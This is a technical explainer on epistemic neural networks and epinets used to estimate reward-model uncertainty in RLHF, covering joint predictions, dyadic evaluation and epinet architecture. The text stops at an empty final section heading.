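# Epistemic neural networks and epinets as uncertainty heads for reward models

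## Reward models and the uncertainty they leave out

An epistemic neural network (ENN) is a neural network with an extra, random input called the epistemic index. Each value of the index gives one plausible version of the function the network is learning. The more the outputs vary across these values, the more the prediction could change with additional training data. One way to build an ENN is to add a small network, called an epinet, to an existing model, often a large pretrained one. Researchers first tested epinets on classification problems and have since applied ENNs to reward models, which score a chatbot's responses according to what people prefer. Human judgments cost money, so it is useful to know which ones a reward model still lacks.

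### From choices to scores

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's preferences. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. Engineers first train a language model to answer users' questions, then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its responses higher.

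Each query in a preference dataset consists of a prompt and two different responses. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) describes the common practice of drawing prompts from a fixed collection, having the language model write both responses, and asking a human rater to pick one. In some interfaces, raters also score the strength of their preference on a five- or eight-point scale, but teams commonly reduce the answer to a single bit before training. The rater picks the better of the two responses, which may still be incorrect.

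Lambert estimates that even a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and that large efforts cost millions. Teams also have to keep buying labels, because labels work best when they rate responses from the current family of models, which keeps changing. Other language models can replace the human raters, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites the cost of human labels as one reason for the growing interest in this approach.

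A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. Engineers remove the last layer, the one that converts the network's internal state into probabilities for the next word. The remaining network, called the backbone, maps a prompt and response to a long vector, the last-layer embedding. A small new network with random starting weights, called the head, then maps that vector to one number, the reward. By default the head is linear, meaning it computes a weighted sum of the embedding's entries. Dwaracherla and colleagues instead used a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of fully connected layers, with two hidden layers of 128 units each. They froze the backbone and trained only the head.

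Raters supply choices, however, and the head outputs scores. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 rule for paired comparisons, connects the two. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The probability that a rater chooses y over another response y′ is

P(y over y′) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Rewards of 2 and 1 give a probability of σ(1), about 0.73, and so do rewards of 12 and 11, because the probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

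Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which for one label is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice the rater made:

loss = −ln σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ).

With rewards of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if the rater chose the other. Each training step raises the chosen response's reward relative to the other's. The gradient with respect to the reward difference has a magnitude of one minus the probability the model gave the chosen response, so labels the model gave low probability change the rewards most. If many raters answer the same query and 73% choose y, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability is also 0.73, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. Training therefore fits the reward difference to the proportion of raters who prefer each response.

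Engineers use reward scores in several ways. The simplest is best-of-N sampling, where the language model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Dwaracherla and colleagues did this with N = 100. Another is to change the language model, which in this role is called the policy. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) take a pair of responses, compute the probability p that a rater would prefer the first, and raise or lower the policy's probability of writing that response in proportion to p − 1/2. A penalty keeps the policy from moving too far in one step. Zhong and colleagues add a third use, picking good examples for further fine-tuning.

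All of these procedures search for high scores, so they will also find scores that are high by mistake. This problem is known as reward hacking. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, lists it among the main reasons to find out where the scores are unreliable.

### Two meanings of 0.5

A reward model that gives two responses equal scores predicts that a rater will choose either with probability 0.5. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) shows what this kind of prediction leaves out, using the example of a network that must label a drawing "rabbit" or "duck". The network may output 0.5 because the drawing is ambiguous and people divide evenly over it, or because the network has not had enough training to learn that nearly everyone would call it a duck.

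A reward model can predict a 0.5 probability that a rater will prefer one response to another either because raters disagree or because the model has seen too little relevant data. Suppose one condolence note is two plain sentences, another is a warm paragraph, and half of all raters prefer each. A perfectly fitted reward model outputs 0.5, and a thousand more labels won't change that. Now suppose one of two answers about an obscure tax rule contains an error that 95% of raters would catch. A reward model trained on nothing similar may also output 0.5, but a few dozen labels would move its prediction for the correct answer most of the way to 0.95.

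The uncertainty in the condolence case is aleatoric, which means it remains no matter how much data anyone gathers. The tax case involves epistemic uncertainty, which more data could remove.

Preference data contains a lot of aleatoric uncertainty. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, even though they had been screened and given detailed instructions. Coin-flipping would give 50%. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), agreement ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%. Excluding the workers who agreed least with others did not make that project's reward model more accurate, so the disagreement was not simply bad work that could be filtered out. Dwaracherla and colleagues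 replaced human raters with a simulator trained on human preferences, and two draws from it on the same query give the same label about 62% of the time, as they would if every query divided the raters roughly 75 to 25.

A standard formula, which *RewardUQ* applies to preference labels, separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Let θ stand for the weights of a reward model, and suppose that several settings of θ fit the data about equally well. Let p(θ) be the choice probability under one setting, and code the label as 1 or 0. Then

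variance of the label = Var[ p(θ) ] + E[ p(θ)(1 − p(θ)) ],

where both the variance and the average E run over the plausible settings. The term Var[ p(θ) ] is the epistemic part, and the other is the aleatoric part.

For the condolence notes, every plausible setting gives 0.5, so the epistemic variance is zero and the aleatoric variance is 0.25. For the tax question, half the plausible settings might give 0.95 and half 0.05, because nothing in the data yet shows which answer is the bad one. The average is again 0.5 and the total variance is 0.25, but 0.2025 of that variance is epistemic and 0.0475 is aleatoric.

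An ordinary reward model cannot make this calculation, because training keeps a single setting of θ and discards others that would have fit the data as well. The model therefore gives only a point estimate of each reward, and its epistemic term is zero by construction, even for prompts unlike anything in its training data.

The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on whether each response is assumed to have one fixed reward. The Bradley–Terry model makes this assumption and places all the randomness in the rater's choice, so any spread in the rewards must be epistemic. Most work on uncertain reward models accepts this. Some models treat the reward as noisy too, so the spread also has an aleatoric part.

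Someone who always queries the pair whose predicted probability is nearest 0.5 will pay for labels on condolence notes as readily as on tax questions, even though the labels on the condolence notes will teach the model almost nothing.

### Ensembles and their cost

The obvious way to get several plausible settings of θ is to train an ensemble, which is a set of networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights, sometimes with different random subsets of the data. Each network is called a particle. The particles converge where the data determine the answer, but where data are sparse they tend to keep some of their initial differences, so the spread of their outputs serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The estimate improves with more particles, since two or three can easily agree by chance.

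An ensemble's memory and compute grow in proportion to the number of models in it. Asghari and colleagues use a language model with about nine billion parameters. An ensemble of ten full copies would have about ninety billion parameters and need ten complete forward passes to score one response. Osband and colleagues observe that practical ensembles often have ten models or fewer for this reason.

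Most of the extra computation is duplicated, though. If all the particles share one backbone, the system computes the embedding of a prompt and response once and passes it to many small heads. Each head has its own random starting weights and training, and outputs its own reward. Asghari and colleagues attach a hundred such particles to their backbone, and the extra parts increase the parameter count by well under 5%. *RewardUQ* also describes an intermediate design, in which each particle has its own small set of trainable adjustments, called LoRA adapters, inside the shared backbone.

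All the heads take the same embedding as input, so no head can account for a difference between two responses that the embedding does not capture. The heads may then all give nearly the same wrong score. A head ensemble measures uncertainty about how to turn the embedding into a reward, but not about the embedding itself. Asghari and colleagues list modeling uncertainty deeper in the reward model among future improvements.

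### ENNs and epinets

Full ensembles, head ensembles and several other designs can all be written as epistemic neural networks (ENNs). A conventional network computes an output f(x) from an input x, while an ENN computes f(x, z), where the epistemic index z is drawn from a fixed reference distribution. An ensemble of K particles is an ENN in which z is a whole number drawn uniformly from 1 to K and f(x, z) is the output of particle z. A conventional network is also an ENN, but its output does not depend on z, so it expresses no epistemic uncertainty.

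This makes the ENN an interface rather than an architecture. A program that selects queries only needs to draw values of z and read the resulting rewards, so engineers can replace the network without changing the program. Holding z fixed across several inputs also yields joint predictions, which are probabilities for several labels at once. These show whether a predicted probability of 0.5 reflects epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty.

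The epinet is one architecture that fits the interface. It uses a single small network rather than separate particles. This network takes features from the base network and an index drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and its output is added to the base network's output.

The two terms are easy to confuse because papers on quite different designs all use the name ENN. Osband and colleagues tested epinets on synthetic classification problems and on image collections, chiefly ImageNet. A follow-up, *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Asghari and colleagues, 2022), added an epinet to BERT, a 2018 language model, to choose which examples to label when training text classifiers. *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) also combines BERT with an epinet.

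The main experiments on preferences between chatbot responses used ensembles of heads. The ENN of Dwaracherla and colleagues has ten small MLP heads on a frozen backbone, and that of Asghari and colleagues has a hundred. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for building preference datasets, also calls its reward model an ENN, and it has the same design, an ensemble of MLP heads on a shared, frozen backbone. The label savings in these experiments are therefore evidence for modeling reward uncertainty but not for the epinet, whose measured advantages over ensembles come from images, synthetic data and text classification. Dwaracherla and colleagues call their architecture "particularly simple" and point to the earlier ENN work for designs that better balance computation and quality.

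### Where the work came from

Most of this research comes from the Efficient Agent Team at DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), particularly Ian Osband and Benjamin Van Roy, who is also at Stanford. They were interested in exploration, or how a learning system should choose its next experience to learn quickly. By 2015 the two were using ensembles for this in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. In 2018 Osband and two co-authors added fixed random networks, now called prior networks, to make the particles of an ensemble differ even before training.

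*Epistemic Neural Networks* aims to provide the benefit of a very large ensemble with a small fraction of the computation. It introduces the term "epistemic neural network" (ENN) because the epinet did not fit the framework of Bayesian neural networks, which represent uncertainty as a probability distribution over the weights of a base network. The paper proves that every Bayesian neural network can be expressed as an ENN, but that some ENNs, including the epinet, have no equivalent Bayesian form with the same base network.

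The 2022 paper on BERT applied the idea to language models and tied it to alignment, the problem of making an AI system's behavior match its designers' goals. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving had recently found ensembles of little use for estimating uncertainty in language models and suggested that the training methods might have to change. The BERT paper, which Irving co-authored, found that well-tuned ensembles did help in choosing what to label, and that an epinet could match them with less computation.

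In their 2024 paper, Dwaracherla and colleagues turned to human preferences and a more ambitious goal. They argue that rating an idea is easier than coming up with one, so enough feedback could in principle lead a model to responses no person would have written. The timing would depend on how much the model learns from each label, and they suggest that choosing queries well might bring it forward by decades.

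## Why good decisions need joint predictions

A marginal prediction gives a probability for one label, such as the probability that a rater will prefer one response to another. A joint prediction gives a probability for several labels together, such as the probability that two raters will both prefer it. Engineers normally train and test reward models on marginal predictions alone. Joint predictions matter when labels cost money because they show how much learning one label would change the prediction for the next.

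### From one label to several

A conventional network can produce a joint prediction only by multiplying its marginal predictions, which treats the labels as independent. For an ENN, Osband and colleagues define the joint prediction for τ inputs as

P(y₁, …, y_τ) = ∫ p(y₁ | x₁, z) · p(y₂ | x₂, z) ⋯ p(y_τ | x_τ, z) dP_Z(z),

where P_Z is the reference distribution and p(y | x, z) is the probability that the network gives to label y on input x when the index is z. In a reward model, each input is a query, and p is the Bradley–Terry probability from two rewards computed with the same z.

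Once z is fixed, the labels are independent, so their joint probability is the product of their individual probabilities. The integral averages these products over z. Averaging each label's probability over z before multiplying would give the product of the marginals instead. For an ensemble, the integral is a plain average over the particles. For a Gaussian index, averaging over many random draws of z approximates it. Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022) used 1,000 draws in *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*.

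Suppose two raters compare the same pair of responses. A "flat" model gives the first response a probability of 0.5 at every z. A "split" model gives it 0.9 for half the values of z and 0.1 for the other half. Both models have a marginal prediction of 0.5, but they disagree about the probability that both raters choose the first response:

flat: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

split: ½ (0.9 × 0.9) + ½ (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.41

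By Bayes' rule, if the first rater chose the first response, the probability that the second rater will too is the joint probability divided by the marginal. The flat model's prediction stays at 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5, while the split model's rises to 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82. The two joint probabilities differ by 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16, which is the variance of the split model's probability across z, the epistemic term in the variance formula given earlier.

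The same calculation works for two different queries. Suppose the values of z that give 0.9 on one tax question give 0.8 on a related one, and the values that give 0.1 on the first give 0.2 on the second. The joint probability is ½ (0.9 × 0.8) + ½ (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.37, and one label on the first question moves the prediction for the second from 0.5 to 0.74. Joint predictions also show which labels would be informative about other queries.

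The usual score for a joint prediction is the joint log-loss, minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the whole set of observed labels. If both raters choose the first response, the flat model's loss is −ln 0.25 = 1.39 and the split model's is −ln 0.41 = 0.89. If they disagree, the split model does worse, with a loss of 2.41, because it gave each way of disagreeing a probability of only 0.09.

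Which model scores better on average depends on the query. For the condolence notes, where raters divide evenly, the expected joint log-loss over two labels is 1.39 for the flat model and 1.65 for the split model. For the tax question, where 95% of raters would make the same choice, it is 1.39 for the flat model and 1.04 for the split model. Marginal log-loss doesn't show this difference, because it is 0.69 per label for both models on both queries.

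### Decisions that marginal predictions cannot guide

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) argues that joint predictions matter for decisions. One of its examples is a service that recommends two films out of four and succeeds if the user enjoys at least one. The user is equally likely to be either of two types. The first type is certain to enjoy film 1 and certain not to enjoy film 2, and the second type is the reverse. Films 3 and 4 each have a 0.73 probability of pleasing one type and a 0.5 probability of pleasing the other.

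Films 1 and 2 are the better pair to recommend, because an unknown user will almost certainly enjoy one of them. With films 3 and 4, a user of either type has about a 13% chance of disliking both. A service that predicted each reaction separately would still choose films 3 and 4, since each has a 62% chance of pleasing the user, compared with 50% for each of films 1 and 2. It can identify the better pair only by predicting the user's reactions to both films jointly.

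Another of their examples is closer to the problem of choosing queries. An agent repeatedly picks one of K options and tries to collect as many rewards as it can. All but one of the options are known to pay out at random half the time. The remaining option either always pays or never pays, with equal probability. The best plan is to try that option first and keep it only if it pays. All K options have the same marginal prediction, 0.5, so an agent with only marginal predictions has no reason to start with the informative one, and the number of tries it needs to find it grows in proportion to K.

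Theorem 1 in *Epistemic Neural Networks* makes the point general. For any number of labels τ, Osband and colleagues construct a decision problem in which perfect marginal predictions lead to choices no better than random ones. With τ = 2, the construction is small enough to check by hand. Each label y₁, y₂ is either 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the two labels always agree. An action is a pair of numbers a₁, a₂, each also 1 or −1, and it earns

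reward = 1 − ((a₁y₁ + a₂y₂) / 2)².

One can read the action as a guess at each label. The reward is 1 if exactly one guess is right, and 0 otherwise. Since the labels always agree, guessing a different value for each label always earns a reward of 1. But the product of the marginals gives each of the four possible label pairs a probability of ¼.

| Action | Reward if labels are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) | Reward if labels are (1, −1) or (−1, 1) | True expected reward | Expected reward under the product of marginals |
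|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) or (−1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| (1, 1) or (−1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ |

Under the product of marginals, every action looks equally good. An agent that breaks the tie at random earns ½ on average, when it could have earned 1 every time.

The theorem shows that such problems exist, not that they are typical or that the loss is always large. In the general construction, random choice earns 1 − 1/τ, so with ten labels the agent gets 0.9 instead of 1. Marginal predictions are also enough for many decisions. For example, a system that returns whichever of two responses a rater is more likely to prefer needs only one probability. Marginal predictions can fall short when the payoff depends on several uncertain outcomes together, or when an outcome will inform later choices, as when someone is deciding what to label next.

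### What a good joint prediction guarantees

Theorem 2 goes in the other direction, and its proof comes from Wen and colleagues. Let P be the best possible joint prediction given the training data, and let P̂ be the model's joint prediction. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to P̂ is

KL(P ‖ P̂) = Σ P(y₁, …, y_τ) · ln [ P(y₁, …, y_τ) / P̂(y₁, …, y_τ) ],

where the sum runs over all combinations of labels. It equals the expected joint log-loss of P̂ minus that of P, so it is zero for a perfect prediction. For any reward between 0 and 1 that depends on the action and these τ labels, the action that looks best under P̂ earns an expected reward within

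√( 2 · KL(P ‖ P̂) )

of the best achievable.

The proof uses the total variation distance between P and P̂, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Replacing P with P̂ can change the expected reward of any action by at most this distance. The agent can therefore overrate its chosen action and underrate the best action by at most this distance each, so its expected reward falls short of the best by at most twice the distance. The distance is at most √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality, so the shortfall is at most √(2 KL). Jensen's inequality then extends this bound from one case to an average over many.

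In the example of the two agreeing labels, P gives ½ to each of two label pairs and P̂ gives ¼ to each of four, so the KL divergence is ln 2, or 0.69. The bound on the shortfall is then 1.18, which is uninformative because the reward cannot exceed 1. The actual shortfall is 0.5. For the bound to guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1, the divergence must be at most 0.005. This can't be checked in practice, because calculating the divergence requires knowing P. Joint log-loss differs from KL divergence by a constant that is the same for all models, so Wen and colleagues recommend log-loss for ranking models on data and keep KL divergence for the theory.

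They also prove a bound for repeated choices. Suppose an agent has K options and uses a form of Thompson sampling, which means drawing one plausible version of the world and choosing the option that would be best in it. If the agent's joint predictions of τ outcomes for every option have an expected KL divergence of at most ε, the total reward it loses over T rounds, compared with always choosing the best option, is at most

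√( ½ K T ln K ) + ( K/√(2τ) + √(2ε) ) · T.

The first term grows more slowly than T, so its average per round shrinks toward zero. The second term's average does not shrink. With 100 options, reducing K/√(2τ) to 0.1 would take τ = 500,000, far beyond what a test could measure. The theorem establishes that good joint predictions are sufficient for exploration, but evidence that a good score on ten labels at a time is enough has to come from experiments.

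Some models learn from a stream of labels without storing them. Wen and colleagues show that even to make accurate marginal predictions at each step, such a model must retain nearly all the information in its past data about future labels jointly. In the two-rater example, the flat and split models both start by predicting 0.5, but after one label they should predict 0.5 and 0.82 respectively. A model that stored only the initial 0.5 would not have enough information to make the right update.

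### Why random test inputs hide the difference

The obvious way to measure joint log-loss is to draw a random batch of test inputs and score the model's joint prediction of their labels. This works when inputs have only a couple of dimensions. In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) compared seven kinds of model on generated classification problems with two-dimensional inputs. The average KL divergence ranged only from 0.122 to 0.130 on single labels, but from 0.947 to 1.375 on batches of ten. They then used the models to make decisions in simulated bandit problems, where an agent learns by choosing among options. Performance on these problems correlated strongly with joint scores and had no significant correlation with marginal (single-label) scores.

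With more complicated inputs, random batches stop being informative. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) explains this with a bag of coins, each with its own unknown probability of heads. One agent predicts heads with probability ½ on every toss and treats all tosses as independent. Its marginal predictions are perfect, but it learns nothing from the tosses. If a test draws ten coins at random from a bag of 10,000, the chance of drawing any coin twice is about 0.45%. When no coin repeats, this agent's joint prediction is exactly right. Its average loss over ten tosses, 6.93, is therefore at most about 0.03 above the best possible.

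The same is true of preference queries. Ten random queries might include a poem, a database error and a question about tax, and a label on one gives almost no information about the others. Increasing the batch size doesn't help enough. In a logistic regression problem with only five input dimensions, the ideal predictor and one that always predicts ½ still differed by less than a factor of two with batches of 10,000.

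The paper's remedy is dyadic sampling. The tester draws two inputs at random, called anchors, and fills a batch of ten by choosing one of the two at random each time. A typical batch might contain one anchor six times and the other four times. The model then jointly predicts all ten labels, and the tester averages the joint log-loss over many batches. In the logistic regression problem, these batches of ten were enough to separate the ideal predictor from the uninformed one, even as the number of dimensions grew.

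With a single anchor, every toss in a batch comes from the same coin, so an agent could get the best possible score by treating the whole bag as one coin. Heads on any toss would then raise its prediction for every other coin, making its predictions useless for choosing between coins. With two anchors, the agent loses points for linking unrelated labels. Only about one batch in 500 contains just one of the anchors.

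Osband and colleagues also applied dyadic sampling to ten real datasets, ranging from measurements of iris flowers to small color photographs. After tuning, none of the models significantly beat an ordinary network on marginal predictions, but their scores on joint predictions differed widely. These joint scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those on synthetic data.

This test does not carry over directly to preferences. The real datasets have one recorded label per input, so every repeat of an image in a batch also repeats its label. That is reasonable for photographs, which people nearly always label the same way, but raters often disagree about chatbot responses. In the condolence note example, copying one rater's choice ten times gives the correct flat model a loss of 6.93 and the incorrect split model a loss of 1.75. A fair test needs a new label for each repeat, either from another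 rater or from a simulator like the one Dwaracherla and colleagues used.

### Exploiting the repeats

Another problem, as Osband and colleagues point out, is that someone could design a "cheating" agent that exploits the exact repeats in each batch. They address this with augmented dyadic sampling, which randomly crops and flips each copy of an image but keeps the original label, so that no two inputs in a batch are identical. All the models they tested on ImageNet had higher losses under this version, but their ranking stayed broadly the same, so the results are unlikely to depend on exact repetition.

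It does not fully answer the objection, though. An ENN whose outputs vary across z independently for each query would do well on dyadic batches, because it links repeats of the same query and treats different queries as unrelated. But it would miss the link between two similar tax questions, and much of a label's value comes from that link. Cropping and flipping would expose an agent that treats a slightly altered image as unrelated to the original, but not one that links near-copies and nothing broader. Text also lacks an equally safe way to make near-copies, since rewording a response can change which one people prefer.

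The paper that introduced dyadic sampling calls it a heuristic and acknowledges that an agent could score very well on it while making very poor joint predictions over large sets of inputs. The paper argues that a model that handles any pair of inputs correctly will usually handle three or more, but it proves this only for Gaussian processes, in which the means and pairwise correlations determine everything else.

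### Outside criticism of joint log-loss

Researchers outside the DeepMind team have questioned the measure. In *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*, Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020) studied regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. They found that marginal scores almost entirely determined joint log-likelihood, which is joint log-loss with the sign reversed. This is partly because points in a random batch are nearly uncorrelated, and partly because errors in the marginal predictions affect the joint score much more than the correlations do.

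Wen and colleagues correctly reply that a low joint loss guarantees good decisions, unlike a low marginal loss, but this doesn't address the complaint that the two scores are hard to tell apart on random batches. Dyadic sampling is a better answer because it makes the labels in a batch depend on one another. It doesn't resolve the other half of the complaint, that a model can improve its joint log-loss just by improving its marginal predictions. A difference in joint scores is therefore informative about epistemic uncertainty only when the marginal scores are close, as they were in the experiments above.

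Wang and colleagues propose a way to separate the two. They keep each model's correlations but replace its means and variances with those of a reference model, then compute the joint likelihood on batches of strongly correlated points. They also test models by letting them choose training data. On synthetic problems, models with more accurate correlations tended to choose better data (correlation 0.762), which supports the claim that joint predictions matter for selecting labels.

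Kirsch, Kossen and Gal (2022), in *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives*, argue that marginal log-loss suits a model that stays fixed after training, while joint log-loss suits one that keeps learning. This follows from the chain rule of probability, which makes the joint log-loss of a batch equal to the sum of a model's marginal losses when it predicts the labels one at a time and updates by Bayes' rule after each. For the split model above, that sum is 0.69 + 0.20 = 0.89. A team therefore has reason to prefer the joint score if it uses its reward model to decide which labels to collect, but little reason to if it trains the model once and then only uses it to score responses.

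They object to dyadic sampling because it tests updates on only two fixed examples at a time. They would rather use examples that the model selects as informative, because these should change its predictions most. In their first experiment, they trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and obtained a range of plausible predictions with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. They then updated each network on five more labeled digits in two ways, by retraining it and by applying Bayes' rule to its joint predictions without changing the weights.

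On informative digits, retraining raised accuracy by 2.0 percentage points, while applying Bayes' rule lowered it by 5.7. On randomly chosen digits, retraining raised accuracy by 1.8 points, and applying Bayes' rule left it unchanged. If the joint predictions had been accurate, the two methods should have given similar results.

This early experiment used one dataset and one method, dropout, which had already ranked among the weaker methods by joint log-loss on the Neural Testbed. The result is therefore better evidence against dropout than against joint log-loss. It does show that real use can be more demanding than a dyadic test. Kirsch and colleagues expect small ensembles to have similar trouble, because a few informative labels can rule out most of the particles. Systems that retrain after each round of labels avoid part of this problem, because they need joint predictions good enough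 to pick useful queries but don't rely on them for the update.

*Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) shows more generally that a model can score better on test data while giving a worse account of what the training data support. In one example, a straight line was fitted to 100 points with a model that wrongly assumed constant noise. Exact Bayesian inference put the slope between 0.63 and 1.07 with 95% probability. The approximation with the best test score put it between −0.29 and 1.99, so a researcher who relied on it could not have concluded that there was any relationship. This approximation scored better because its wider predictions covered more of the noisy data. Similar reversals occurred in an example with only ten training points, even though the model's assumptions were correct.

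Their examples use marginal scores, but the reasoning also applies to joint scores. On a test set from a single real dataset, a model scores well if its predictions are close to the process that produced the labels, and it can do this without having the right amount of epistemic uncertainty. An overconfident model that happens to be right will score better than a suitably cautious one. The Neural Testbed largely avoids this by averaging over many generated problems, because exact Bayesian inference then has the lowest expected loss of any method that learns from the same data. That advantage depends on knowing how the problems were generated, and nobody knows the equivalent process for human preferences.

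## How an epinet is built and trained

With slightly changed symbols, Osband and colleagues write a base network with an epinet added to it as

f(x, z) = μ(x) + e_L( sg[φ(x)], z ) + e_P(x, z).

Here μ(x) is the output of the base network, φ(x) is a vector of features copied from inside it, z is the index, and sg marks a stop gradient. The epinet is the sum of e_L, a small network that learns, and e_P, a prior network whose weights never change. In a reward model, x would be a prompt and response, and f(x, z) would be one plausible reward.

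### The base network, the index and the learnable part

The base network supplies the part of the prediction that does not depend on z. It can be a pretrained model with frozen weights or a new one trained with the epinet. Without the base network, the epinet would have to learn the whole task and could not stay small.

The features usually come from the base network's last hidden layer, as Osband and colleagues suggest for BERT. For small synthetic problems, the DeepMind team also appended the raw input to these features.

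The stop gradient matters only when both networks train together, not when the base network is frozen. As training works backward from the loss to find how each weight should change, the stop gradient treats the features as constants, so the epinet's share of the error changes the epinet's weights but not the layers that computed the features. The base network still learns through μ(x). Osband and colleagues found that the stop gradient more reliably produced models that did well on new data, although their ablations do not vary it. *E-PINNs* (2025), which adds epinets to networks that solve physics equations, uses it for the same purpose.

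The index z is a list of D independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution. It can take infinitely many values, whereas the index of a ten-particle ensemble can take only ten. D was 8 on the Neural Testbed, the collection of generated problems described earlier, and 30 on ImageNet. *TerraBind* (2026), a model that predicts how strongly molecules bind to proteins, uses 256.

The learnable part is an MLP, written g, whose output is multiplied by the index:

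e_L(φ, z) = g([φ, z]) · z.

The brackets mean that g receives the features and the index joined into one vector. For a single output such as a reward, g returns D numbers, and the dot product with z reduces them to one. For C classes, g returns D numbers per class.

An MLP that took z as an extra input could learn to ignore it. With the dot product, if g ignores z, it returns a vector v that depends only on the features, but the output v · z still varies with z unless v is zero. In this case, v · z has mean zero and variance |v|², the squared length of v, so the base network sets the average prediction and the length of v sets the spread.

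The dot-product form is still partly a matter of convenience. *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (Jeon, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), which used an epinet to recommend new videos on Facebook, traces the dot product to linear bandits, where an agent learns the value of each option with a linear model. The paper calls its extension to neural networks "ad-hoc" and suggests deriving forms better suited to sigmoid and softmax outputs. Bradley–Terry reward models use a sigmoid, so the same concern applies to them.

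### The prior network

At the start of training, the learnable part outputs values close to zero. Without a prior network, f(x, z) would barely change with z, and an ordinary loss would give it no reason to change more later. The prior network supplies the initial variation. On the Neural Testbed it consists of D tiny random networks p₁, …, p_D, each with two hidden layers of five units. The epinet weights their outputs by the entries of the index:

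e_P(x, z) = α · ( p₁(x) z₁ + … + p_D(x) z_D ) = α p(x) · z.

The prior scale α sets how uncertain the model is before it has any data. For ImageNet, Osband and colleagues added two prior networks together. One had the same design as the learnable part but its own random weights, and the other was a set of 30 small convolutional networks that took the image itself as input.

The idea comes from *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018), which considers an agent that has never received a reward. Every particle in the agent's ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in places the agent has never visited, so the agent has no reason to explore. If each particle trains together with its own prior network, the particles still agree where there is data, but some predict high rewards in unvisited places.

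One test used a grid with N rows, which an agent crosses in N steps. Each step to the right carries a small penalty, and only an agent that goes right every time receives the reward of 1. An agent exploring at random needs on the order of 2^N attempts. With N up to 60 and ensembles of 20 members, only the ensemble with added prior networks scaled to large grids, and its learning time grew roughly as N³.

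An alternative that pulled each particle's weights back toward their random starting values did much worse. They suggest this is because a network has a huge number of weights but few outputs, so it makes sense to express prior beliefs about the outputs. With a separate prior network, the starting weights also don't have to serve as both a prior and a good place to begin training. Dwaracherla, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hypermodels for Exploration*, add that a wide prior would otherwise require large starting weights, from which gradient descent tends to learn too slowly.

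Later work has changed the prior network in several ways. *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (Muhammad and Lahlou, 2025) uses the output of one randomly chosen prior network instead of the weighted sum. On a 16 × 16 grid with four separate high-reward regions, this version found all four within a limited budget, while the standard epinet did poorly. *TerraBind* reports that a prior network pretrained on synthetic data can better represent bounded, skewed measurements, which random networks do not naturally produce.

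### One training step

Training uses ordinary gradient descent, except that each example meets several values of the index. In outline:

```
repeat:
    draw a batch of examples (x, y)
    draw n indices z from the standard Gaussian
    for each example:
        run the base network once to get μ(x) and φ(x)
        h = φ(x), treated as a constant
        for each index z:
            f = μ(x) + g([h, z]) · z + α p(x) · z
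            record loss(f, y)
    total = average recorded loss
            + λ × (sum of squared trainable weights)
    adjust g, and the base network unless it is frozen,
    to reduce the total
```

The number λ sets the strength of weight decay, a penalty that pulls trainable weights toward zero. The prior networks p appear in the calculation but have no trainable weights.

On the Neural Testbed, Osband and colleagues trained the base network and epinet together with n = 8 indices per step. On ImageNet, they froze a trained ResNet image classifier and used n = 5. The epinet needed 9 passes through the training data, compared with 90 for the ResNet. Jeon and colleagues drew a single index per step.

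### The cost of a prediction

To make predictions for one input, the system runs the base network once and keeps μ(x) and φ(x). It then draws as many indices as it needs and runs only the epinet for each.

Osband and colleagues used 1,000 indices per image. The 1,000 epinet passes together accounted for less than half of the model's total computation, and suitable hardware can run many of them in parallel. Even a few indices gave better joint predictions than the base network alone, and the predictions kept improving beyond 1,000. The statistics in *TerraBind* stabilized at about 1,000 indices. Thompson sampling needs only one plausible function at a time, so Jeon and colleagues drew one index for each recommendation round.

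However, a thousand indices are not as useful as a thousand independently trained particles. If g does not depend on z, every output is a weighted sum of the same D numbers, and further draws of z only give a more precise estimate of the same distribution.

An epinet for rewards can be much smaller than one for images. The ImageNet epinet has 50 hidden units, a 30-dimensional index and 1,000 output classes, so its last layer has 50 × 30 × 1,000 = 1.5 million weights. With a single reward as output, the same layer would have 1,500.

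### Why an ordinary loss can give good joint predictions

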